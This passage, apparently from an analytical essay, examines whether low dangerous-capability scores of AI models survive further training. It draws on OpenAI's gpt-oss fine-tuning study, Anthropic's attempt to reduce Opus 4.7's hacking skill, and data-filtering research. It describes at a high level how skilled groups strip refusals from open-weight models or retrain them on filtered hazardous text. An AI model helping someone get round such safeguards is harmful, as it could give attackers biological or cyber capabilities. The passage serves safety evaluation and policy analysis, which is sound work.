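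Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on additional biology text, because halving the text lowered its scores so little. That may be right for ordinary biology. But they also list adding back the filtered documents among the methods that might have raised the scores further, and they didn't try it. How capable gpt-oss could become with the most hazardous knowledge is therefore still unknown.

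### Trying to weaken one skill: Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has tried a more direct form of avoidance. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the company said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them relative to its other skills. ITPro and The Decoder reported that Anthropic had deliberately held the model back, but the experiment may not have worked.

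thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, sums up the model's hacking ability as similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic's published scores fit that description:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known vulnerabilities) | 73.8% | 73.1% | −0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 80.8% | 87.6% | +6.8 |
| OfficeQA Pro (reasoning about documents) | 57.1% | 80.6% | +23.5 |
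| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 83.7% | 79.3% | −4.4 |

If coding skill normally spills over into hacking, a model that improved this much at coding should also have improved on CyberGym. It had room to improve, since Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the same test, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7*. We would expect a flat score if Anthropic's efforts had roughly cancelled the spillover.

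There are more ordinary explanations, though. Some of the coding gain may be inflated, because OpenAI's audit implies that a model that had never seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified would be unlikely to score much above 84%. Scores also change between releases for no obvious reason. Opus 4.7's score fell more on web search, a skill no developer would want to weaken, than on CyberGym.

The next release suggests that any reduction was small or didn't last. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, without its safeguards, was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests. Anthropic says it kept hacking tasks out of Opus 4.8's training, so general progress apparently outweighed whatever the company did to Opus 4.7. Alternatively, Anthropic may not have repeated the experiment.

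How closely Opus 4.7's score reflects the capability that fine-tuning could bring out depends on how Anthropic limited the model's hacking skill. If Anthropic taught an already skilled model to do worse at hacking, the skill is probably still easy to recover, perhaps with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. If the model never learned the skill, teaching it would take longer. Anthropic could test this by briefly fine-tuning Opus 4.7 on hacking exercises and seeing how fast its score rose. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the weights.

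### Who could do the further training?

If a model's weights are private, only the developer can freely retrain it, unless someone steals the weights. A low score on a test that elicits the model's abilities well is then a reasonable guide to what ordinary users can do with it, and any further capability that retraining could bring out matters mainly if the weights are stolen. If the weights are public, anyone can retrain their own copy, so a low score describes only the version the developer released.

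Most people who might misuse an open-weight model couldn't retrain it the way OpenAI retrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. But a novice doesn't have to do the training. People already publish versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed, and a skilled group could share a model with added hazardous knowledge in the same way. What people can get an open-weight model to do therefore depends on the most skilled people willing to retrain it and share the result.

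A low score is also more informative in some domains than in others. Hazardous biology depends partly on precise facts found in a small fraction of documents, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on such knowledge. A strictly filtered model that does badly on hazardous biology, even with search tools, probably can't help a beginner much. An attacker would have to find or write the missing text before retraining could change that. The low score is much less reassuring about a state with its own biologists, which could supply the text and easily afford the computing.

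Hacking ability is harder to withhold, because training on ordinary programming teaches so much of it. Practice material is also easy to find, since the public competitions used for many hacking tests could supply training exercises. If a strong open-weight model does badly at exploitation only because its developer left out such exercises, I would expect its low score to become outdated quickly. The gpt-oss experiment is the best evidence against this, but it used a much weaker model than today's best.

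Developers withhold very little data or training for AI research and other autonomous work, so an attacker has less to add. Wallace and colleagues left AI self-improvement out of their study because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and they thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to help much.

O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while but not to hold up as models become more capable, partly because a better model can reason about hazardous text that someone gives it.

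A developer planning to release weights could report how its model's scores rise with further training, for instance after spending $100, $10,000 and $1 million. OpenAI's study comes close to reporting the score at $1 million for gpt-oss. It compared the retrained model with other open-weight models and concluded that the release would add only a little to the existing danger. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one of them seeming like a large increase.
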